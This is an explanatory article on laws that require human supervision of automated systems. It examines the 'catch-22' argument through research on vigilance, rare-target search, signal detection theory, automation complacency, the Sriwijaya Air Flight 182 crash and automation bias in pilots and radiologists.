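# The regulatory catch-22 in laws that require human supervision of automated systems

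## Human-supervision requirements and the case that they defeat themselves

A supervision requirement is a legal rule that allows an organisation to use an automated system only if a person watches it, reviews its outputs or can override it. European data-protection law has relied on one since the 1990s, the EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a broader one, and similar rules govern police facial recognition and cars that steer themselves. These rules are meant to protect people by having someone there to catch the machine's errors. Research on attention and on trust in machines gives reason to doubt that people do this well when the machine is usually right. Critics build on that doubt to argue that supervision requirements defeat themselves.

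A caseworker in a benefits office might have to review 300 machine recommendations in an eight-hour day, which gives her 96 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. Each recommendation is to pay, refuse, or ask for more evidence, and no payment starts or stops until she clicks. If the system is wrong once in a hundred cases, three of the day's recommendations are wrong, and nothing on the screen marks them. If she approves all 300, her record differs from a perfect reviewer's by only three decisions.

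The figures are invented, but real agencies face similar pressures. Michigan's health department ran an AI tool over 17,500 food-aid cases in three months, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026), which is about 270 per working day. Careful checking also reduces the time that automation saves. Gizmodo reported that Nevada's unemployment agency turned to AI to draft rulings on benefit appeals, and that officials expected drafting time to fall from several hours to five minutes in some cases. A spokesperson told The Nevada Independent that human review can add 10 to 30 minutes. At that pace, a reviewer can check 16 to 48 rulings in eight hours, far fewer than the 300 cases in the example, although an appeal ruling does take longer to read than a routine payment decision.

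A formal power to overrule an automated system also does not guarantee that anyone can use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help each person got. Client advisers had the authority to override it. But they had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or forbade it, according to *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions. In Britain, Home Office officials use a tool that recommends immigration actions. The campaign group Privacy International says officials must write an explanation when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. The Home Office told the UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, that the tool suggests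 which action staff might consider next and frees their time for casework. Both accounts can be true, and on both of them accepting a recommendation takes less effort than rejecting it.

### Presence, participation and effectiveness

Agencies tend to respond to such worries with an assurance. FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* reports that an official of the US Department of Veterans Affairs told a House subcommittee that a trained employee, never AI, decides every disability claim. That assurance does not specify which of three duties the employee is fulfilling.

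A duty of *presence* requires only that a person be there. The safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 would have satisfied it, because she was at the wheel, though she was watching a television show on her phone. A duty of *participation* requires that no decision take effect until a person acts on it. The caseworker who approves all 300 recommendations unread satisfies this duty, but she is a nominal reviewer, formally in charge while in practice approving what the system proposes. A duty of *effectiveness* requires that supervision be able to prevent or reduce harm. The caseworker does not satisfy this duty, even if her paperwork is complete.

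The word "effective" covers two standards. The EDPS considers oversight effective when it tangibly improves outcomes, chiefly by preventing or mitigating harm. Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, is more about capacity. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal study of penalties under oversight rules, reads it as requiring that a human be able to override the system, and treats mere presence as neither required nor enough. A person can have that ability for years and never use it when it is needed. An inspector can check for an override button and a training certificate in an afternoon, but to check outcomes, they must find out which recommendations were wrong.

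### Taking part in a decision and overseeing a process

The caseworker approves each case before it takes effect, whereas a self-steering car keeps going whether or not the driver watching it acts. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish these roles by what happens if the person does nothing. If the process stops, the person is a "gate" and takes part in the decision. If it continues, the person is a "switch", able to stop or redirect a process that runs without them. Engineers have long graded automation on a scale of levels, but Baum and Laux point out that this scale obscures the distinction. At one level the computer acts only if a human approves; at the next it gives the human a limited time to object and acts unless they do. These levels are adjacent on the scale, but silence blocks the action at the first and allows it at the second.

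Here, a *reviewer* is a supervisor who approves or rejects outputs case by case, and a *monitor* is one who watches a running system continuously. The two roles have different weaknesses. A reviewer sees a recommendation before forming her own view. A monitor has little to do for long stretches, and the Scottish Law Commission records a "problem of passivity" among people in that position.

Baum and Laux go further and use "overseer" only for someone outside the decision chain who is systematically prepared and well placed to intervene in ways that substantially reduce risk. Having to click "approve" does not make someone an overseer. They conclude that a well-run switch under Article 14 may protect people better than the gate that Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) seems to require when it restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". Their definition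 is a proposal, which they say is not meant to explain the AI Act's own terms, and a court could define oversight differently. Even then, the only plausible overseer would sometimes be the person already working inside the process. Our caseworker would then have to help make the decisions and also check them independently. Baum and Laux suggest adding a separate overseer higher up who looks at patterns across many cases, or designing the software to show where her judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

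Supervision also differs in timing. A person can act before the system does, by setting the limits within which it may operate. Emergency braking in a car is too quick for anyone to correct in the moment, but someone can set the distance at which it triggers and revise it with experience. A person can also act during operation, while there is still time to stop a particular output, or afterwards, once the output has taken effect. A clerk who checks a week's decisions on Friday, before any letter leaves the building, is still supervising during operation because the decisions have not yet taken effect.

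Supervision after the event takes two forms. An auditor who reviews past logs can improve future decisions but can't help the people already harmed. A complaints handler can correct an individual decision if the person affected complains. EU law uses this second form for online platforms, which may remove content automatically but must involve appropriately qualified staff when a user contests the removal. Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto, in Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), doubt that such late review is enough to repair the damage. The EDPS regards supervision during operation as potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still intervene before harm occurs. The catch-22 argument is aimed mainly at this kind, because it depends on someone noticing a rare failure as it happens, whereas setting a limit in advance or reopening a disputed case does not.

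### Green's survey of 41 policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 documents that set out official requirements or guidance on human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Green found them by searching for recent legislation on AI and privacy, following up academic and news coverage, and looking for documents from the vendors and managers of controversial risk-assessment tools in the United States. Twenty-three were proposed or enacted laws, eight were policy guidance, and ten concerned the American tools, which predict reoffending or child neglect. Green drew his categories from the documents themselves, based on the central principle each one stressed, and identified three approaches.

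| Approach | Documents | Type of document | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | All proposed or enacted laws | Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing" |
| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | One law, three items of guidance, ten documents on US risk tools | Canada's directive on automated decisions says a human must make the final decision in federal cases with high impact |
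| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Two proposed or enacted laws, five items of guidance | A Washington State law demands "meaningful human review" of high-impact government decisions that use facial recognition |

The restriction on "solely" automated decisions comes closest to a duty of presence. Green observes that, read literally, it stops applying as soon as an organisation adds any nominal human involvement. Many of these laws also let the person affected request human intervention afterwards, which puts the burden on someone who may not know that a machine made the decision. The discretion approach imposes a duty of participation, under which the official must make the decision and be free to depart from the algorithm's advice. The seven documents that require "meaningful" input are aimed at effectiveness, but Green found no precise definition of the word in any of them. He did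 find three recurring components: the reviewer should have the competence and authority to disagree, understand how the system works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on the output. These components describe a well-equipped reviewer but do not measure how many errors she catches.

The numbers cover only the documents Green collected, not all the world's laws. Many of the drafters of the twenty documents restricting "solely" automated decisions followed the GDPR, so these are not twenty independent judgements that the rule is right. Ten of the fourteen documents in the discretion group concern the American risk tools. Green also defined human oversight as judgement exercised at the moment an algorithm produces a specific prediction or decision, so his survey mostly covers reviewers rather than drivers and other monitors. He was writing when the AI Act was still a proposal.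 The survey does establish that lawmakers in many countries were using similar words for duties that demand quite different things.

### The argument in five premises

The alleged "catch-22" in supervision requirements takes its name from Joseph Heller's 1961 novel. An airman in the novel can avoid dangerous missions if a doctor finds him insane, but asking for that finding proves he is sane.

1. The law permits the system only under effective human supervision.
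2. Effective supervision means noticing and correcting the system's failures.
3. People cannot do this reliably when failures are rare or when the system's advice is usually right.
4. Systems good enough for the law to permit fail rarely.

Therefore an organisation can meet the duty in form but not in substance.

5. Compliance in form does harm of its own.

Premise 1 concerns the duty to supervise effectively. A law that required only a supervisor's presence would not create a catch-22, because any firm could comply fully by hiring someone. The objection to such a law would be that it requires too little. Premise 2 concerns the supervisor's job, which is measured by two rates. The *hit rate* is the share of wrong outputs that she catches, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs that she overturns. Supervision has to do well on both, because a caseworker who rejected every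 recommendation would catch every error but make the system useless.

Two separate mechanisms support premise 3. The first is that problems are rare, so monitors become less attentive and reviewers fall into *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, even when it is wrong. The second is that the machine is better at the task than the person supervising it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described both mechanisms in industrial plants and flight decks. Operators could not keep watching a display on which very little happened for more than about half an hour. They also had to check a computer that management had installed because it worked faster than they did and took more factors into account. Bainbridge concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task".

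Later writers on AI have taken up the point about superiority. Sterz, Baum, Biewer and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), note that many AI systems are built mainly to make better decisions than human experts, which makes it odd to appoint a human expert to correct them. Green adds that judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one. The problems of rarity and superiority call for different remedies. A supervisor who never tired or grew complacent would overcome the problem of rarity, but she could still judge the case worse than the system she was checking.

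The catch comes from premise 4. A British example shows how a system's improvement changes the supervisor's work. The Department for Work and Pensions uses a tool that matches the health condition on a benefit claim to a standard list, and a member of staff then reviews the case. The first version, used from 2020 to 2024, found the right match 35 per cent of the time and the current one does so 87 per cent of the time, according to The Independent's *DWP reveals how it is using AI to make decisions on benefits*. In a batch of 300 claims, that is a fall from 195 wrong matches to 39. With the old tool, a reviewer who accepted every match would have been found out almost at once. The department says it now trains staff to check the result and not simply accept it, but staff would have had little need of that instruction when two matches in three were wrong. An error in every eighth case is still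 not rare. On this argument, though, reviewers will find it harder to stay alert as errors become rarer, and the law would not allow a system that failed often enough to keep them alert.

The intermediate conclusion makes two claims. The first is that formal compliance is easy, because a firm can produce a named supervisor, an override button and a log of approvals. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes the outcome as people who seem to fulfil their supervisory responsibilities while giving up independent judgement. This claim alone would show only that the requirement has a loophole, which lawmakers can close. The second claim is that substantive compliance cannot be achieved, so even a well-funded firm acting in good faith would fail. Only the second claim makes the situation a catch-22, and it depends on how strictly one reads "cannot" and "reliably" in premise 3.

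Premise 5 is the critics' claim that a nominal reviewer makes things worse, beyond adding expense. The EDPS warns that organisations may neglect testing because they expect a human check to catch the defects, and Green argues that supervision policies lend legitimacy to flawed systems and shift the blame to front-line staff. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) adds that relying on AI gradually erodes the expertise its supervisors need. If these harms outweigh the value of the errors that supervisors do catch, a supervision requirement would leave people less well protected than no requirement at all.

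## Watching for rare failures: the limits of sustained attention

During the Second World War, British aircrews used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. The radar observers were well trained and highly motivated, yet they missed more of the blips on their screens as a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, and his experiments began the laboratory study of *vigilance*, the ability to stay alert to something for a long time. The *vigilance decrement* is the decline in detecting rare signals as a watch goes on. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review for the US National Academies on the work of tank crews, describes it as the most common finding in the field.

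Fatigue is a broader condition than the vigilance decrement, and a person can bring it to work after a bad night or build it up over a long shift. *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement* reports that some researchers regard the decrement as a form of mental fatigue. But the decrement doesn't require a long shift and can begin within minutes. Distraction means that something else, such as a phone, has taken the person's attention. Carelessness means that the person isn't trying, which hardly fits the observers over the Bay of Biscay.

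In practice these conditions reinforce one another. A person whose vigilance has dropped is easier to distract and more likely to grow drowsy, according to *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, so it is hard to name the cause after an accident. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, a legal critique of oversight duties, Htin presents the Uber safety driver, who was watching a television show on her phone, as an example of the vigilance decrement. Boredom may well have led her to the phone, but watching a show is distraction, which an employer can forbid, unlike the decrement.

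### Mackworth's clock test

In the test Mackworth published in 1948, volunteers watched a six-inch pointer travel round a blank white face. It moved one step every second, but 12 times in 20 minutes it skipped a step, and the volunteers had to report each skip. About one movement in a hundred was a skip, the same rate as the wrong recommendations in the caseworker's daily pile. According to Shalev's *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, some volunteers watched for an hour, some for two hours, and others for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them.

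Accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two hours. Volunteers who took a break recovered fully. Later experiments with many other tasks found a similar decline, which is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15.

Two of Mackworth's variations help show whether the volunteers had simply stopped trying. In one, they also had to wait for a telephone message, which came after an hour and urged them to do better. Their performance rose sharply when it arrived, although waiting for it had lowered their performance overall. In the other, a second display showed an aircraft entering a danger zone, and Mackworth warned the volunteers to expect more signals then, but this made no difference. So the volunteers were able to do better, but telling them in advance that the next stretch mattered did not make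 them do so.

Bainbridge cited Mackworth for the claim that it is "humanly impossible" to monitor for unlikely abnormalities, but the clock test does not support a conclusion that strong. The 10 per cent fall shows that people quickly get worse at watching, yet Mackworth's volunteers were still reporting skips after two hours. Anyone who argues from the vigilance decrement that supervision cannot work has to explain why a loss of that size would make it fail.

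The size of the loss also depends on the task. People miss more when harmless events come faster, even if the share of events that matter stays the same, so raising a supervisor's caseload is likely to increase misses. Memory demands and faint signals also make performance worse. In one experiment with three simultaneous displays, performance declined from the first signal. Jack Adams and his colleagues found little or no decline over several hours when people monitored between 6 and 36 sources, but those people missed many signals throughout. Consistently poor detection is hardly better for a supervision requirement, because the errors a supervisor misses can still harm people.

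Most of these tasks are artificial and deliberately dull. Researchers have also reported the decrement outside the laboratory, in air traffic control, nuclear plants, security-camera rooms and airport baggage screening. But the laboratory figures don't transfer to a particular job. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (2025) describes the prevailing view that a task's demands determine how likely a decline is, how soon it starts and how far it goes. Shalev adds that nobody yet knows whether the decline over an hour is the same phenomenon as the decline that newer tests produce within minutes.

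### Too much effort or too little to do

Psychologists agree that performance usually declines but disagree about why. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) write in *Advances in vigilance research* that the cause is still a central open problem after more than 75 years of research.

Overload theories hold that watching for rare signals is hard work that drains a limited supply of mental resources, and that a task without pauses gives the supply no time to refill. As evidence, proponents point out that performance declines more steeply on harder tasks. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* (2026) cites experiments in which accuracy fell further when the watcher also had to hold locations in working memory.

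Underload theories, by contrast, hold that watching is so monotonous that people begin to respond automatically and their minds wander. An early version held that monotony lowers arousal, but *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* notes that this could not explain why people feel strained and tired after such tasks. Later versions, built on mind wandering, can accommodate the strain. In a hybrid called resource-control theory, people gradually lose control over where their attention goes. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* reports that vigilance and executive control decline together.

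The dispute matters to whoever designs the supervisor's job. If overload causes her attention to lapse, she needs shorter watches and less to process. But if underload is the cause, giving her less to do makes the lapses worse.

### Rare targets that stay in view

The signal in Mackworth's experiment was a brief skip of a pointer. A monitor at the wheel of a self-steering car also has to catch brief signals, but the caseworker's file stays on her screen until she clicks. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws this distinction between vigilance experiments, with their fleeting signals, and the work of radiologists and baggage screeners, who study an image for as long as they choose. Even when they can keep looking, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the *prevalence effect*.

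In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. The searchers missed about 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and about 30 per cent when one picture in a hundred did. The same searchers did much the same task in both conditions, with only the frequency of targets changed.

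Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff raised an early challenge in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), arguing that people who seldom see a target get into a rhythm of answering "no" and press the key too soon. When searchers could correct their last answer, many of the misses disappeared. If that were the whole explanation, an "undo" button would help reviewers considerably. However, later attempts to remove the effect have mostly failed, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes it as particularly stubborn.

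The best evidence from a real job comes from breast screening, where three or four women in every thousand have cancer. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe had mammographers read the same cancers in two settings. The mammographers missed 30 per cent of them in the clinic, where cancer is rare, and 12 per cent in a session where cancers were common, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. Harder images cannot explain the gap, because the cancers were identical, and neither can inexperience, because the readers were specialists. However, the settings differed in other ways, since a reader in a test session knows it is a test, and Evans and her colleagues warn against relying too heavily on one study. Airport screeners also show the effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95 per cent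 for them, but without a matching figure for common targets, that figure does not show how much of the failure is due to rarity.

Each kind of error can also be much rarer than a system's overall error rate suggests. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches by people playing a baggage-screening game with 78 forbidden items. Players spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time. Thirty of the items appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found those only 27 per cent of the time. A game carries no real stakes, but the caseworker's three errors a day could easily be of different kinds, such as a misread date, a merged identity and a wrongly applied rule, and she might meet each kind only a few times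 a year.

These searchers were all looking at pictures. A benefit file is text and numbers, and finding an error in it may take inference as well as careful looking, so the percentages don't apply to the caseworker. The effect probably still runs in the same direction, for a reason that has little to do with eyesight.

### What an ideal observer would do

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence, separates how well someone can tell wrong outputs from correct ones and how readily she calls an output wrong. Suppose each file leaves the caseworker with a degree of suspicion that one can place on a scale. Correct recommendations produce scores that scatter in a bell curve around 0. Wrong ones produce scores in a bell curve of the same width around some higher value. The distance between the two centres, counted in standard deviations, is her *sensitivity*,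 written d′. If H is her hit rate and F her false-alarm rate, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. She also needs a *criterion*, the level of suspicion above which she overturns the recommendation. Lowering the criterion catches more errors and also overturns more correct decisions. Her sensitivity stays the same.

An ideal observer sets the criterion to get the most out of the evidence she has. Let p be the share of outputs that are wrong, and suppose that missing an error and overturning a correct decision are equally costly. She should overturn a recommendation only when her evidence is more than (1−p)/p times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one. When half the outputs are wrong, that ratio is 1. When one in a hundred is wrong, it is 99, since she now needs strong evidence to outweigh the odds that the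 machine is right. On the scale of suspicion, the criterion sits at

d′/2 + ln((1−p)/p) / d′

Suppose a supervisor has a d′ of 2, which is a respectable sensitivity. When half the outputs are wrong, her criterion is 1, and she catches 84 per cent of the errors while overturning 16 per cent of the correct decisions. When one output in a hundred is wrong, the criterion rises to 3.3, and she overturns only about one correct decision in 2,000 but catches just 10 per cent of the errors. Her detection rate falls even though she is no more tired, no less able, and still making the best possible use of her evidence.

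For the caseworker with 300 recommendations, three of them wrong, the arithmetic gives these daily averages:

| How she decides (d′ = 2) | Errors caught, out of 3 | Correct decisions overturned, out of 297 | Mistakes remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Ideal criterion, both mistakes equally costly | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| Ideal criterion, a missed error ten times as costly | 1.3 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
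| Criterion suited to a system that is wrong half the time | 2.5 | 47 | 47.6 |

Under equal payoffs, the best possible reviewer is almost indistinguishable from one who approves everything unread. She catches about one error every three and a half days. Laziness is therefore not the only reason reviewers miss rare failures, and urging her to try harder would change the result only if it led her to change her criterion or look at better evidence.

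The table also shows two things a regulator can change. The first is how much a missed error counts. A wrongly stopped benefit may do far more harm than a needless second look, and if a missed error counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the ideal reviewer catches 44 per cent of errors instead of 10, but also overturns nearly five correct decisions each day. There is some evidence that real searchers respond to payoffs. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards improved the detection of rare targets, though prevalence still influenced searchers more than reward did. The second is how easily errors can be told apart from correct outputs. With equal payoffs and one error in a hundred, raising d′ from 2 to 3 lifts the ideal hit rate to about 49 per cent, and a d′ of 4 lifts it to 80. To reach those levels, a reviewer would need better information than the file now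 gives her.

People seem to shift their criterion in the direction the theory predicts, but not as far as the ideal. A searcher with a d′ of 3 and a neutral criterion would miss about 7 per cent of targets at 50 per cent prevalence, as Wolfe's searchers did. At 1 per cent prevalence and equal payoffs, an ideal searcher with the same d′ would miss 51 per cent, whereas Wolfe's searchers missed 30. This comparison assumes a good deal about the searchers' criterion and how serious they thought a miss would be. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that low prevalence typically reduces false alarms along with hits, as a stricter criterion would.

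Part of the vigilance decrement may have the same origin. In many experiments, the watcher's hits and false alarms both fall over the session while her sensitivity holds steady. *Vigilance and Target Detection* suggests that she may simply be learning how rare the signals are. If so, much of Mackworth's curve would reflect a sensible adjustment. Sensitivity seems to fall mainly in very demanding tasks, where signals are hard to make out or events come fast.

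The theory can't explain every miss, though. Cox adds that searchers also give up sooner when targets are rare, so they gather less evidence. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared 60 people searching at 10 and 50 per cent prevalence and attributed most missed rare targets to mind wandering, which wouldn't affect an ideal observer. If they are right, an employer could prevent some of those misses by holding the searcher's attention, but misses that come from a rational criterion will remain until the payoffs or the evidence change.

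### Monitoring a machine that usually works

In the experiments described so far, people had to detect the signals themselves. When people supervise automation, the machine detects most problems and they must catch the ones it misses. They may start to check less because the machine has usually worked. This is called *automation complacency*, and it is closely related to automation bias.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people run a simple flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while a computer monitored the gauges for malfunctions, and they had to step in when it missed one. The computer's reliability stayed constant, either low or high, for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for the rest. After about 20 minutes, the people with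 constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at catching the computer's failures.

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) ran a smaller version of the experiment with 24 people, reported in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*. They programmed 16 malfunctions into every ten minutes. The computer caught 14 of these (87.5 per cent) at high reliability and nine (56.25 per cent) at low reliability. People whose computer alternated between the two levels soon caught more than 80 per cent of the failures it missed, far more than people whose computer's reliability stayed constant. When the computer stopped detecting malfunctions for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but still did not match the alternating group.

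In the 1992 results, people in the constant group who had the 56 per cent computer did no better than those who had the 87.5 per cent one, which surprised the experimenters. People became complacent because the machine behaved the same way all the time, even when that meant missing seven malfunctions in sixteen. These results don't show that better machines get worse supervision, although critics of supervision requirements often cite this line of research as evidence that they do. Parasuraman and his colleagues suggested that complacency could limit performance with automation that was 99 per cent reliable or better, but they did not test any.

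When watching the gauges was the participants' only task in the 1993 experiment, they detected failures very efficiently, and the computer's reliability made no difference. Complacency of this kind therefore seems to depend on having other work to do, as a pilot does, or a caseworker who answers the telephone between files. It is less applicable to a reviewer who only reviews. But failures in the simulation were frequent by the standards of any deployed system, so the experiment does not show that a dedicated monitor would stay alert through a week without a failure.

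*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

### Bainbridge's ironies and the loss of Flight 182

Bainbridge also described what happens to people who used to control a process and now only watch it. Their manual skills decay, so a once-expert operator who takes over may overcorrect and make the plant swing above and below its target. They also lose what later writers call *situation awareness*, a working knowledge of what the system is doing and where it is heading. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A monitor who must take over in seconds has no such time, and she takes over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

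Automatic control can also hide a fault by correcting for it, until the correction reaches its limit and the operator has to take over a problem that is already severe. An alarm could warn the operator earlier, but Bainbridge asked who would notice if the alarm stopped working. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Her last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most spending on training.

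Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, a Boeing 737, crashed into the sea about five minutes after leaving Jakarta on 9 January 2021, killing all 62 people on board. Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, published its final report in November 2022, and AeroInside's *Sriwijaya B735 at Jakarta on Jan 9th 2021* reproduces long extracts from it. As the aircraft climbed through about 8,100 feet, the autothrottle, which controls engine power, tried to reduce power on both engines. Friction kept the right lever from moving, so the autothrottle compensated by pulling the left lever further back, and the uneven thrust began to pull the aircraft to the left. The autopilot, which was turning the aircraft right, countered with the controls on the wings.

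For about a minute this worked, and the fault was largely hidden from anyone not looking at the levers or the engine gauges. Sixty-eight seconds after the left lever began to move, the wings were level when the aircraft should still have been turning right. Six seconds later it was banking left. An alarm sounded at 83 seconds, when the aircraft was tilted 37 degrees. The captain disconnected the autopilot, which had been limiting the roll, and then made the roll worse by turning the control wheel left for four seconds. He may have thought the aircraft was tipping too far to the right, because the autopilot had been holding the wheel that way.

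The aircraft also had a device to guard against this fault, but it acted late, which is the kind of alarm failure Bainbridge had asked about. The device should have shut off the autothrottle once the two engines were pushing unevenly and the wing controls were working to compensate. The KNKT estimated that these conditions were met 30 seconds before it acted. The investigators thought a false reading of the position of a panel on the wing might have caused the delay.

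The KNKT listed six contributing factors, including poor maintenance and gaps in training. It was cautious about the pilots' role, saying that complacency about the automation and a tendency to see what they expected "might have led to a decrease in active monitoring". Htin is less cautious, citing the crash as an illustration of the vigilance decrement and saying that the pilots failed to monitor the engine instruments for several minutes. The official timeline has about 85 seconds between the first movement of the lever and the disconnection of the autopilot. The autopilot had been on for little more than three minutes, according to the times in Aviation Safety Network's *Loss of control Accident Boeing 737-524 (WL) PK-CLC, Saturday 9 January 2021*. Complacency and a hidden fault explain such an early lapse better than the vigilance decrement, which typically takes a quarter of an hour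 to reach half its full extent.

Like the people watching the 56 per cent computer, the pilots stopped checking a machine that had a bad record. Pilots had reported 65 autothrottle problems on this aircraft since 2013. In March 2020 uneven thrust rolled it as far as 41 degrees to the left, and the captain who recovered it safely was later the captain of Flight 182, according to *B735, en-route, north northwest of Jakarta Indonesia, 2021*, a summary of the final report. Flight data showed that the levers had moved apart seven times before the crash, and none of the pilots investigators interviewed had noticed until something else alerted them.

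The investigators also tested other pilots in simulators of the same situation. Those pilots also overlooked the split levers until they scanned the gauges, but in the Jakarta sessions they had enough time to recognise that the aircraft was leaving its path. This is evidence that the task was possible, but weaker evidence that a crew on a routine flight would have managed it, because pilots in an accident investigator's simulator have good reason to expect something to go wrong.

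## Over-reliance on automated advice

The crew of Flight 182 missed a fault that had not yet set off an alarm. A supervisor can also accept a machine's answer even though other evidence in front of her contradicts it. Both failures are forms of automation bias. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who studied this bias in airline pilots in the 1990s, described it as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

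An *omission error* means missing a problem because the system did not flag it. A *commission error* means following a wrong recommendation without checking it, or despite evidence against it. The caseworker makes an omission error if she lets a forged payslip through because her software, which normally flags suspicious ones, did not flag it. She makes a commission error if the software recommends refusal for lack of a medical certificate and she refuses even though the certificate is in the file.

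Automation complacency, or reduced checking, often leads to omission errors, but commission errors can happen without it. A supervisor may follow wrong advice on her first day with a system, before a good track record could lead her to check less. She may even follow it after checking, if she explains away what she finds.

Following a reliable machine is often sensible, as the ideal observer's choices showed, so accepting a wrong output does not in itself prove bias. A researcher also has to show that the person would have done better without the advice. The usual method is to have people answer alone and again with the machine's help, then count the right answers that turn wrong after bad advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeat the task with AI at least two weeks later.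 They measured an automation bias rate of about 7 per cent, and cite rates of 6 to 11 per cent from earlier medical research.

The opposite failing is *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to discount automated advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. One way to see both failings on a single scale is the *weight of advice*. If I is a person's initial estimate, A the advice and F her final estimate, then

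weight of advice = (F − I) / (A − I)

A pathologist who first estimates 40 per cent tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60 and settles on 50 has given the advice a weight of 0.5, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it fully). Rosbach and colleagues note that 0.5 is generally rational when the advice is well intentioned and independent of one's own estimate, yet people on average give advice a weight of only about 0.3. General practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI gave its advice a weight of 0.54. So people do not defer to advice by default, and a rule designed only to make supervisors more sceptical could worsen some supervisors' judgements.

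### The flight-simulator experiments

Aviation Today (2000) describes an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which 80 student volunteers flew a basic flight simulator. Half had a computer aid that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The aid was very reliable, but when it failed to report an event or recommended the wrong action, the students who had it did far worse than those who had only their instruments. Some followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and their instruments, which were always right.

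Both groups faced the same events, so the experimenters could rule out general carelessness as the cause of the omission errors. *Automation*, a report on this research, attributes the errors to the presence of the aid. It also describes a modest improvement in performance on the events the aid handled correctly. A designer therefore has to weigh a small gain on most events against a large loss on a few, and whether the aid helps overall depends on how often it fails.

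Professional pilots who flew airliners with electronic displays made automation errors, as students did. Mosier and colleagues found that when the pilots later explained their decisions, they tended to "remember" confirming cues that had never appeared. This is a problem for any regulator who tries to establish that supervision is effective by asking supervisors what they checked.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

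In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. The researchers chose a category to suggest for each mammogram and presented it as the output of an AI system, so they controlled which suggestions were wrong. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

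| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to the radiologists' accuracy when the automated suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced group was more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, but still misclassified more than half of the mammograms. The radiologists did not also rate the same mammograms without help, so the suggestions may not explain all of these errors. Some of the twelve mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been hard to classify, and choosing the exact category is a stricter test than deciding whether to call a woman back.

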